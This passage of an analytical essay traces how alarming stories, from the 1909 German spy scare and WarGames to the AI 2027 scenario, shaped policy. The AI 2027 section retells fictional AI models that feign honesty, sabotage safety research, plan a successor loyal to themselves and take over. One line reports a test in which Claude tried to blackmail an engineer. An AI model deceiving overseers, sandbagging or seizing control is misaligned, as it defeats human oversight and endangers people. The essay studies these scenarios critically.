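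The reasoning was circular. Readers learned from the story and its publicity what a spy looked like, they reported people who fit that description, and Edmonds presented the reports as evidence of the network in the story. An expert's check of a concrete mechanism is supposed to protect officials from this error, but it does not work if the expert's evidence comes from people who have read the story.

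The Home Office and the Post Office advised moderation, but the subcommittee did not take their advice. Its report of 24 July said the evidence had left "no doubt" about an extensive system of German espionage, according to an extract, published by AbeBooks, from Christopher Andrew's history of MI5. Richard Haldane, the war secretary and the subcommittee's chairman, had said much the same at the first meeting, before anyone had presented systematic evidence. Less than a year earlier, he had told the Commons that there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large German network.

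Morrison thinks the political climate changed Haldane's mind. Haldane had created an Expeditionary Force to fight overseas, and a public that expected an invasion might refuse to let it leave. In a letter from this period, he called the stories reaching the War Office "almost always ridiculous" but worried about the nervousness behind them. A small counter-espionage office would have been an inexpensive way to calm people. The letter doesn't prove that this was his reason, though, because the stories he ridiculed were about German plans to invade and seize the dockyards. He could have dismissed those and still believed that some Germans were spying.

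Haldane also complained in the letter that the public had come to see Germany as the enemy, which made it harder to improve relations. If better relations could have made war less likely, the scare added to the danger that Le Queux and Roberts said they wanted to prevent.

### Whom the Secret Service Bureau looked for

The government set up the Secret Service Bureau later in 1909 under two heads. Vernon Kell, formerly Edmonds's deputy, dealt with espionage in Britain, and his section became MI5. Mansfield Cumming ran agents abroad, and his section became MI6.

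German records studied by the historian Thomas Boghardt show that the spy network Kell faced was weak. Between 1903 and 1906 German intelligence persuaded a few Germans living in Britain to report on French shipping. When Britain replaced France as the likely enemy, even they were reluctant to continue. From 1911 the spymaster Gustav Steinhauer tried to build a proper network, but hardly any German resident would join. He had to recruit criminals, some of them straight from prison, and most sent him little of value.

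Le Queux had identified almost exactly the wrong people. In 1915 he wrote that the real danger came from Germans who had lived in Britain for years and married Englishwomen, and he wanted to intern them. Many of them had turned Steinhauer down.

Kell's early suspects would have fitted easily into the novel. In his report on the Bureau's first six months, he judged two Germans guilty because they drove regularly to the coast, and a third because of the way he held the reins of his carriage. Another German, who said he was in Britain to study English, was suspected after an officer who dined with him found his English perfect. Some suspects lost their jobs although the Bureau could prove nothing against them. William Klare really was a German agent, though an unsuccessful one, and the Bureau framed him by arranging for a Portsmouth barber's shop to offer him a report on torpedoes.

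The new secrecy law was drafted long before Parliament saw it. Edmonds had shown the subcommittee the German legal code and praised its wide powers of arrest, and the subcommittee received a complete draft bill to include in its report. In 1911 ministers took the Official Secrets Act through Parliament without debate, assuring members that it only remodelled an 1889 Act.

The new Act went much further than the 1889 Act, which had punished people who entered places such as fortresses and dockyards to obtain information wrongfully. A court could now infer a harmful purpose from a defendant's conduct or "known character", without proof of any particular harmful act, and in some cases the defendant had to prove an innocent purpose. The list of protected places grew to cover railways, roads, and gas, water and electricity works, the sort of places Le Queux's saboteurs attacked. In an emergency,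 a police superintendent could authorise a search without a magistrate's warrant.

### Did Britain need the Bureau anyway?

The best defence of the Bureau is that Britain needed it whether or not the spies existed. In 1909 no British agency could say with confidence how many German agents were in the country, and an office that looked and found very few would have been worth its small budget. Kell began with a staff of two. Germany did send agents before the war, and a court convicted one of them, Armgaard Graves, in July 1912. Cumming's work abroad did not depend on Le Queux's network being real.

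This is a good reason to have a counter-intelligence service, but it doesn't justify the way this one worked. If the service was meant to find out whether a spy network existed, its staff needed to be able to conclude that there wasn't one. In his introduction to a modern edition of Le Queux's *Spies of the Kaiser*, Nicholas Hiley argues that the book inspired a generation of secret service officers and led MI5 on a nationwide hunt for an enemy that did not exist. By 1912 Kell was also proposing press censorship and courts-martial for civilians in wartime. Liberal ministers resisted most of his proposals until August 1914, then adopted them within days of declaring war. Much of this would probably have happened without any novel, since governments at war often take such powers.

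Le Queux claimed credit for the Bureau, with more justification than most authors who say they changed policy. Reports from his readers are in the subcommittee's file, whereas no known document from the drafting of Reagan's computer directive mentions *WarGames*. But the government acted on the least accurate part of his warning.

### From an open telephone line to a federal crime

The teenager in *WarGames* got into a military computer through an open telephone line. The obvious lesson was to secure the computers, and Reagan tried to do that with a directive, NSDD-145. In October 1984, a month after he signed it, Congress created the first federal computer crimes, which it rewrote two years later in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

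The idea was already seven years old. A government audit in 1976 had found 69 computer-related crimes against federal programmes, which had cost more than $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a computer crime bill the next year, but it failed, partly because other members thought it gave the federal government too much power. Representative Bill Nelson introduced a modified version in 1981. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) contains the transcript of a hearing on his bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

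In the summer of 1983, the film *WarGames* and the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, made computer crime famous. *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film, cites Stephanie Schulte's finding that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. Schulte calls this a "media panic".

That September, a House science subcommittee held a hearing in a room packed with reporters and at least 16 video cameras. One of the 414s testified, and so did Geoffrey Goodfellow (1983), a security researcher who had broken into computers as a teenager. He said that the 414s had reportedly entered one system with the username "test" and the password "test", and he blamed administrators for failing to take basic precautions, such as making users choose better passwords, disconnecting callers after several wrong attempts, and encrypting the stored list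 of passwords. He also asked for explicit criminal laws, so that injured parties could prosecute and others might be deterred.

The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials concluded in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that, despite the media's interest in hackers, the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the computers. It recommended a national commission, more research, and better training.

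The bill that passed came from another subcommittee, which dealt with crime. The film site Throwbacks reports that members of Congress called the film "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer". If the quotation is accurate, they were impressed by how well the film showed the intruder's equipment rather than the open line that let him in.

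The 1984 law made it a felony to gain unauthorised access to classified information in a computer, and a misdemeanour to gain unauthorised access to the government's computers or to financial records held by banks. *Computer Crime* (1986), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, traced some of the motivation for finally acting to publicity about hackers. It called the importance of teenage hackers "overblown" and noted that simple safeguards could have prevented many of the break-ins. But it also found wide agreement that existing laws on theft, fraud and trespass did not clearly cover some computer abuses. The new law filled a gap, but it could do little to protect a computer with an open line and the password "test". Reagan's main worry was foreign intelligence services, which the threat of an American misdemeanour charge would hardly deter.

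### How the law grew, and how the Supreme Court narrowed it

In its report *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected calls for the broadest possible statute and agreed with businesses that self-protection was the best way to prevent computer crime. It left government employees out of the new offence of trespassing in a federal computer if they merely exceeded their authorised access within their own department, for example by looking at data they weren't supposed to see. The committee preferred to leave those cases to workplace discipline.

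But the phrase "exceeds authorized access" stayed in another part of the Act, which then covered financial records. In 1996 Congress extended that part to information on any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean almost any computer on the internet. In its report on the amendment, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited comments to congressional committees by the attorney general, the director of the FBI and a Secret Service official, whose agencies would all use the law. Some prosecutors and courts later read the phrase as covering people who were allowed to see information but used it for a forbidden purpose.

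The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, as part of an FBI sting. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work. The justices held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised access only by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The majority pointed out that the government's reading could make a criminal of an employee who sent a personal email from a work computer.

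The law may also have made some computers less safe. Hack Curio, an online collection on hacking, criticises the Act for letting prosecutors criminalise curiosity or activism. Someone who finds an open line without permission may not report it for fear of prosecution, so it stays open. The Justice Department evidently saw some risk of this, because in 2022 it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

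### Why officials reach for what they have

Kingdon argued that people who already have a solution look for problems to attach it to, which explains much of why governments draw the wrong lesson from a warning. When a story alarms officials, they tend to focus on whichever problem in it their own institution can already solve.

The summer of 1983 was almost a natural experiment, because several institutions reacted to the same hackers, and in some cases to the same film. The National Security Agency drafted a policy that gave itself a larger role. A science subcommittee wanted research and a commission, and a crime subcommittee wrote a criminal law. In draft testimony, the FBI supported the pending crime bills although, as a White House memo of October 1983 noted, it had no accurate statistics on computer crime. In the same testimony, an FBI official asked for better protection for the bureau's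 own radio system.

These institutions could draw the wrong lesson without anyone in them being cynical. A crime subcommittee can't change a hospital's passwords, but it can write a criminal law, and its members may sincerely believe the law will help. Edmonds may have been just as sincere about the spies he warned of.

The explanation can be too easy to apply, because almost anything an institution does is something it was able to do. It is more convincing when a proposal predates the story and would have been the same if the story had been different. Roberts's proposal for conscription meets both conditions, since he wanted it first against the French and Russians and then against the Germans. The computer crime bills meet the first condition but perhaps not the second, because a film about a dishonest bank clerk would have suited Ribicoff's bill better than *WarGames* did and might have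 led to a law that dealt more with insiders.

### Do dramatic stories about AI narrow the choices?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) worry that dramatic accounts of AI limit which options officials consider. They examined one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments stop its development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants free markets to build AI as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants the communities that AI harms to have power over it, including the power to refuse it.

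Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp treats the future as almost fixed unless people adopt its remedy. Policy-makers then hear about a few extreme choices and neglect more flexible ones, such as monitoring systems in use and revising the rules as harms appear. They see the same thinking in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the amount of computing power that goes into a model to trigger regulation. In their view, this equated scale with danger and overlooked harms to workers and the economy.

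The 1909 subcommittee is some evidence for this worry. Tversky and Kahneman's remark about compelling scenarios suggests that officials picturing thousands of saboteurs are unlikely to ask whether Germany has only a handful of incompetent agents.

But Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they don't know how these ideas reach policy-makers, and a resemblance between a manifesto and a regulation isn't evidence that one influenced the other. The computing threshold has a simpler explanation: a regulator can measure computing power before a model has harmed anyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the UK AI Security Institute as pluralistic, because it studies present harms as well as catastrophic risks. If talk of catastrophe always crowded out other concerns, that institute is one of the first places we would expect to see it.

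Officials also have to narrow their options at some point, because a policy window can close if no single proposal has emerged. An advocate with only one remedy may still be right about the danger. Roberts proposed the same remedy for every invader, but his case failed in 1908 because Asquith's inquiry decided that a surprise invasion wasn't possible.

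## Is a forecast told as a story a better instrument than a novel?

William Le Queux set his German invasion four years in the future, but he was writing a thriller and never had to defend the date. Like his novel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) has a year in its title, and one of its two endings is a catastrophe. Its five writers presented it as their best guess about when superhuman AI would arrive, and wanted people to be able to judge later who had been right. This makes it easier to check than a novel, but it also gave the writers more to lose if they were wrong.

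### Two war stories for military readers

Books about future wars had already borrowed some of the methods of forecasting. General Sir John Hackett, who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group in Germany, wrote *The Third World War* (1978) with several other senior officers and advisers. It reads like a history published soon after the war. Soviet forces attack West Germany in August 1985, and NATO holds them off because its members have spent the previous few years strengthening their non-nuclear forces. The Soviet Union then destroys Birmingham with a nuclear missile, NATO destroys Minsk in reply, and the Soviet state collapses. Hackett wanted real governments to pay for a similar build-up of non-nuclear forces.

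Hackett's book was a bestseller, so it got attention, but it is hard to credit it with more than that, because NATO governments had agreed in 1977, a year before it came out, to aim for 3 per cent annual growth in defence spending after inflation. Readers had little reason to hold it against Hackett when August 1985 passed without a war. He was arguing about what NATO would need if a war came, and he could have made the same argument with any year.

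*Ghost Fleet* (2015), by the security analyst P. W. Singer and the writer August Cole, is an ordinary novel in which China and Russia attack the United States and hidden flaws in Chinese-made microchips cripple American aircraft. It also has several hundred endnotes about real technology. Singer and Cole briefed military audiences on it, and the armed services put it on reading lists. The Pentagon later ran a programme for uncrewed ships called Ghost Fleet Overlord, but "ghost fleet" was already a nickname for mothballed ships, so the name is weak evidence that the novel influenced the programme.

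A sceptical officer can use the endnotes to check whether a weapon in the plot exists, but not whether one event would lead to the next. The second is harder to establish, and it is the main thing a forecast-style scenario is supposed to offer.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, in dated instalments that begin in mid-2025. At first its AI agents can order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet but often fail. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without them. In mid-2026 China, short of advanced chips, brings its AI companies into a single national effort. In early 2027 it steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of one of OpenBrain's best models.

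After that the pace increases because AI is doing more of the research that produces the next AI. The scenario gives a month for each milestone:

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best engineer's coding work, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 |
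| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |

In September 2027, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest rather than for being honest, and it has acquired goals of its own. It intends to design a successor loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, as though they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it.

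In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings, which Eli Lifland, one of the writers, describes in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If the committee votes to keep racing, AI systems soon run the company and much of the government, and in 2028 they begin building robot factories very quickly. The United States and China agree to hand control to a jointly designed AI, not knowing that the systems negotiating for each side share neither country's aims. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee instead votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and builds systems that do what people want, although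 it has had only a few months to make sure.

Lifland and his colleagues thought the first ending more likely. They wrote the second partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were, and partly to work out what success would require. They tried to write a version in which the world slows down long enough to be confident about safety, but could not make the international politics seem realistic. Lifland considers this a useful discovery, and it may be. But Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people generally judge an event unlikely when they can't think of a good story that leads to it. The five writers' failure to imagine a realistic long pause is some evidence that one would be hard to arrange, but it may also reflect the limits of their imagination.

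### How the story and the forecasts fit together

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who published a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. According to the AI Futures Project's foreword, that scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted several developments more than a year before ChatGPT, including American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who joined the project, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who didn't check the date could mistake the 2021 scenario for a slightly garbled history. This record is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo, but a weaker one than it looks, because few people revisit the 2021 scenarios that turned out badly.

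The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop war games and on comments from more than 100 readers. War games have a clear advantage over writing a novel because the author doesn't choose every character's next move. Alexander rewrote several drafts and the final text to make them more engaging.

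Technical supplements cover computing power, security, the goals an AI might acquire, the date of the superhuman coder, and the speed of progress after that. Lifland told AXRP that, roughly speaking, the team calculated the figures for computing power first and wrote the story to fit them. The forecasts of dates and speed came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. By then, moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes.

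The year therefore came largely from Kokotajlo's own estimate when the project began. Readers could still check the published model. Lifland credits two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal, with finding real faults in it, which he and his colleagues corrected, though he disagreed with titotal about whether such forecasts are worth making. Readers rarely check novels this way. But the year in the story had not come from the model, so those fixes did not make the story more accurate.

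Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction tries to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. By that definition Hackett's book is fiction, since he knew what he wanted NATO to do before he began. The AI Futures Project says it was not aiming at any particular ending and does not recommend even the slowdown ending (its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, does propose a policy). But readers can't verify a writer's intentions, and people who already expected AI to be dangerous chose what would happen at each step.

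### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. Two events together cannot be more probable than either one of them, because every future that contains both also contains each. Yet people often judge the combination to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction effect or conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported a test of this on 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14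 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high.

Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. But the group asked about both the invasion and the suspension gave a higher probability than the group asked about the suspension alone, even though its prediction required more to happen. A suspension with no stated cause is hard to picture, and the invasion supplied a cause. A good scenario supplies a cause for every event, so it is likely to have the same effect on its readers, including professional forecasters.

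The probability of a whole story falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Most people would call each step likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is about 35 per cent. Each step has to be about 93 per cent likely for the whole story to have an even chance.

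*AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and its writers did not think all of them likely. For example, they had to give Agent-4 specific goals. Lifland recalls thinking the ones they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, which alone makes the exact story improbable.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was one of many possible futures and that the real one would probably differ from it in many ways. He and his colleagues defend the story as an illustration of a class of outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exact sequence has a 1 per cent chance, but that a hundred other sequences also end with AI systems in control and together have a 24 per cent chance. An official should then worry about the 25 per cent chance that AI systems end up in control. The biological weapon in the story, for example, is not essential to the warning, because Lifland thinks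 that once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, humanity has already lost control, whatever those systems do next.

The defence works only if the writers say what belongs to the class. Evidence could count against the claim that "AI does most AI research, and its developers then lose control of it". If the class is "something goes badly wrong with AI", almost any bad news would confirm it. The writers are also less sure of the ending than a casual reader might suppose. Lifland puts the chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone at below 50%, and says many of his colleagues put it close to 50% when they published.

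Lifland also points out that a story made up only of likely events can be misleadingly quiet. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event, an author who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few surprises. But a surprising event is also easy to mock, because the particular one the author picks will almost certainly not happen.

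The other part of the defence is that detail makes claims specific enough to dispute. Someone who says only that AI might take over can never be proved wrong. The AI Futures Project had to decide who would vote, how far behind China would be and what goals the AI would have, so anyone who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong. The project offered prizes for rival scenarios to encourage this, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

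### What the dates bought

About a million people visited the scenario's site in the first few weeks, a large audience for a long document with technical appendices. Lifland says the attention was in around the top tenth of the range of outcomes he had expected. He thinks the title helped focus people on how soon AI might arrive. Hackett's and Chesney's books sold well without anyone believing their dates, so a story can find readers without a forecast. But a forecast gives people something to argue about each time a new AI model comes out.

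The dates also let the writers check their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that most descriptive predictions were on schedule. The table gives some of the results, and the last row comes from a later assessment.

| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
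|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI research into one national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

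In that later assessment, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of that increase may come from a change in the calculation, because the project had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among its clearest misses. It judged the chapter "Coding Automation" very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", which covers mid-2026, more of a miss.

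The authors graded themselves, and the result depends on how they average the grades. In the first assessment, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75 per cent or more. But they published the predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet, so others can average them differently. They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely contained an error. One important indicator was running at 66 per cent of the predicted speed when measured against the faulty line, and at 104 per cent when measured against the correct one.

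The most important part of the story, how much AI speeds up the work of making better AI, is also the hardest to grade. Everything after early 2027 depends on it. In early 2026 the writers decided that they had overestimated this speed-up at the start, and that its level at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. For coding alone, the August update mentions a study by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, which found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought those figures were too low because AI enthusiasts had been less willing to take part. In a survey, staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average estimate of 4 times. Kokotajlo settled on 2. An official's adviser could check the mechanism in *AI 2027* much more closely than the one in most novels, but would find that its central quantity was uncertain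 by a factor of more than three.

### What the dates cost

When the AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task. That year was the mode of their forecast. Their median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, was later. The two differ when the possible dates stretch far into the future. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 45 per cent after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances don't add up to more than 50 per cent until 2029.

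Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for more than two years, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Alexander's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but few people remember a subtitle. The later changes appear in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026):

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
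|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The writers complained that several newspapers had compared their old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The same newspapers had also presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. That January, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, as though Kokotajlo had set a fixed date for the end of the world and then postponed it.

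The complaint is fair, but the project had chosen the title. It added a note about the mode and the median to the foreword only in November 2025. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader told Kokotajlo that he was giving everyone a year or two, and Kokotajlo replied that he had always described the date as uncertain. The reader answered that, for better or worse, the number had become the project's claim to fame.

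The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, objected from the beginning that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He repeated the charge in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, after Kokotajlo revised his estimate. He argued that policymakers in Washington had taken their ideas about AI from podcasts that promoted the scenario and refused to let him reply, and that American policy now rested on a fantasy. He also thought such stories helped AI companies raise money by making their products seem more powerful than they were.

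Marcus is right that the future will almost certainly not follow the script, as the writers themselves had said, but the same is true of any detailed forecast, including a reassuring one. His more serious point is that readers mistake a vivid possibility for a likely one, and the example of the Istanbul forecasters suggests that experts do too. But he was overconfident himself when he stated as fact that AGI would not arrive before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Neither side has yet been proved right. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project's estimates had moved slightly earlier again, and its writers calculated that if events moved at 75 per cent of the story's pace, AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027.

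Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI policy, was angry about the new dates and felt he had been sold something false. Krishnan left the post at the end of June 2026 without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Marcus had an obvious interest in the story, but if he described Krishnan's reaction correctly, it shows a risk that forecasters face and novelists don't. An official who has treated a forecast as a promise may feel cheated when it slips by two years and be slower to believe the next warning, even if the danger hasn't changed.

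### What a novel does better

A novel can engage a reader's feelings in a way that *AI 2027* hardly attempts. Its main characters are a company, a committee and a series of numbered AI models, and the president has no name. Green and Brock thought attachment to characters was one way stories change beliefs. Nobody seems to have tested *AI 2027* against a novel. In the nearest experiment, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a NATO scenario made a satellite attack feel closer but didn't change views on policy very much.

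Lifland believes a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more willing to finish it. But people may notice fewer faults in a more engaging scenario, as Green and Brock's absorbed readers did. Alexander's rewriting probably attracted many of the scenario's readers, but it may also have made them less inclined to open the supplements.

Novels and films also stay useful for longer than dated forecasts. Matt Hancock could use *Contagion* nine years after its release because it didn't predict a pandemic in a particular year. If 2028 begins without superhuman AI, some people will dismiss everything in *AI 2027*, including parts that don't depend on the date, such as the difficulty of telling an honest AI from one that has learned to seem honest.

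Officials can benefit from a forecast without depending on its predicted year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios, not as dates to plan around. The RAND report, which language models largely drafted under the direction of human researchers, notes that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The AI Futures Project makes the same comparison in its foreword. The agreement is not entirely independent, since Kokotajlo commented on the RAND report, as did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of such short timelines.

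Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. *AI 2027* tries to show this with two endings that start from the same facts and differ mainly in how the committee votes. The attempt is rough because the writers don't say how much a vote to slow down would improve the odds, and they think the slowdown needed luck as well.

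The report also recommends setting observable triggers for reviewing plans. Its examples are AI systems that can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Both are close to steps in *AI 2027*, and an official could adopt them without believing any of that scenario's dates.

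## Do AI takeover scenarios have the readers, the timing and the mechanism?

JD Vance is probably the most senior official to say in public that he has read an AI takeover scenario. The American vice president mentioned *AI 2027* in an interview dated 21 May 2025, seven weeks after it came out. His remark is firm evidence of attention on the scale of five degrees of influence, because he volunteered it at the time and had nothing obvious to gain. It is much harder to show that the scenario changed what he, or anyone else in power, wanted the government to do.

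### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist and podcast host, that he "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (transcript of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Six days earlier, Douthat had interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

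The remark came at the end of a list of worries, most of which did not come from the scenario. Vance feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to other people, that bank accounts would become unsafe, and that AI would disrupt communications from space. He was fairly relaxed about jobs, since cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He hoped that Pope Leo would provide the moral leadership that Washington was not equipped to give.

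Readers of *AI 2027* have drawn opposite conclusions from this answer. Some think the scenario made it possible to discuss a pause. In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and three months later he would not rule out stopping. "I don't know" was a real concession from a vice president whose government wanted above all to beat China. But Vance was only answering a question, and it was Douthat who raised the idea of a pause.

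Others think *AI 2027* strengthened the case for racing. Much of its plot is a contest with a Chinese rival, and even in the ending where people survive, the United States first concentrates its computing power in one project and keeps its lead. An official could easily conclude that safety depends on America winning. One speaker on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode on US-China relations, thinks that *AI 2027* and an earlier essay series, *Situational Awareness*, "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help cause it by describing it as inevitable.

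Both readings give too little weight to what Vance already believed. American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027* appeared, and he would probably have given much the same answer without reading it. He still held that view after reading the scenario, and there is no sign that he got it from there. He is not known to have asked for a briefing or a study afterwards, whereas Reagan reportedly did after *WarGames*.

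Vance's later unease about AI seems to have had a different source. In September 2026 he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). His example was a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. This unease fits his hopes for the Pope better than it fits *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from how companies train their systems.

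### Lawmakers, *The Matrix* and two races

Five weeks after the interview, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have conquered humanity. He told his colleagues that they had just seen "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control".

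He then turned to China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would use it to "surveil and suppress us". No government controls the machines in *The Matrix*, so the clip did little to support that point. But he also said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe", and that he was working on a bill to that effect. His speech therefore contained both readings of Vance's answer within about a minute.

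*The Matrix* does not explain how today's AI could lead to a machine army, so the committee's staff had nothing to check. Krishnamoorthi used the film to illustrate a concern he already had.

One witness, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, tried to separate the two ideas. He said America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". In his written statement, Beall (2025) was grateful that headlines about the first race had at least partly woken people up, but he thought the second got less attention because it had no precedent. Another witness in the same session, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, warned that America could fail if it let fear slow it down.

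Some of the members' questions came closer to the mechanism of a takeover than the film did. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about strategic surprise from AI systems that carry out their own research, which is the central step in *AI 2027*. Thirteen months later, Moran co-sponsored a bill to let officials shut down dangerous models. He is a better example of a receptive official than Vance because his interest was on record well before the events that prompted the bill. But nobody has shown that his interest came from a story, and Dunn's question came from a company's research.

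The same goes for a House roundtable in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". By then, many members were worried about Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model that the company considered too good at hacking to release widely. The only science fiction mentioned was *Star Trek*, which a Missouri Republican used to praise an AI-run factory.

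AI takeover scenarios therefore partly meet the condition of having a receptive elite reader. Vance read the scenario, and Douthat described him as the administration's point person on AI, but a vice president cannot sign an executive order, and his public answer stayed close to existing policy. According to Marcus, a White House adviser who had taken the scenario seriously later felt misled by it. Several members of Congress were clearly inclined to worry about losing control of AI before the summer of 2026. None of them is known to have got that worry from a scenario, and each would need hundreds of colleagues to agree before acting on it.

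### From a break-in to a resignation

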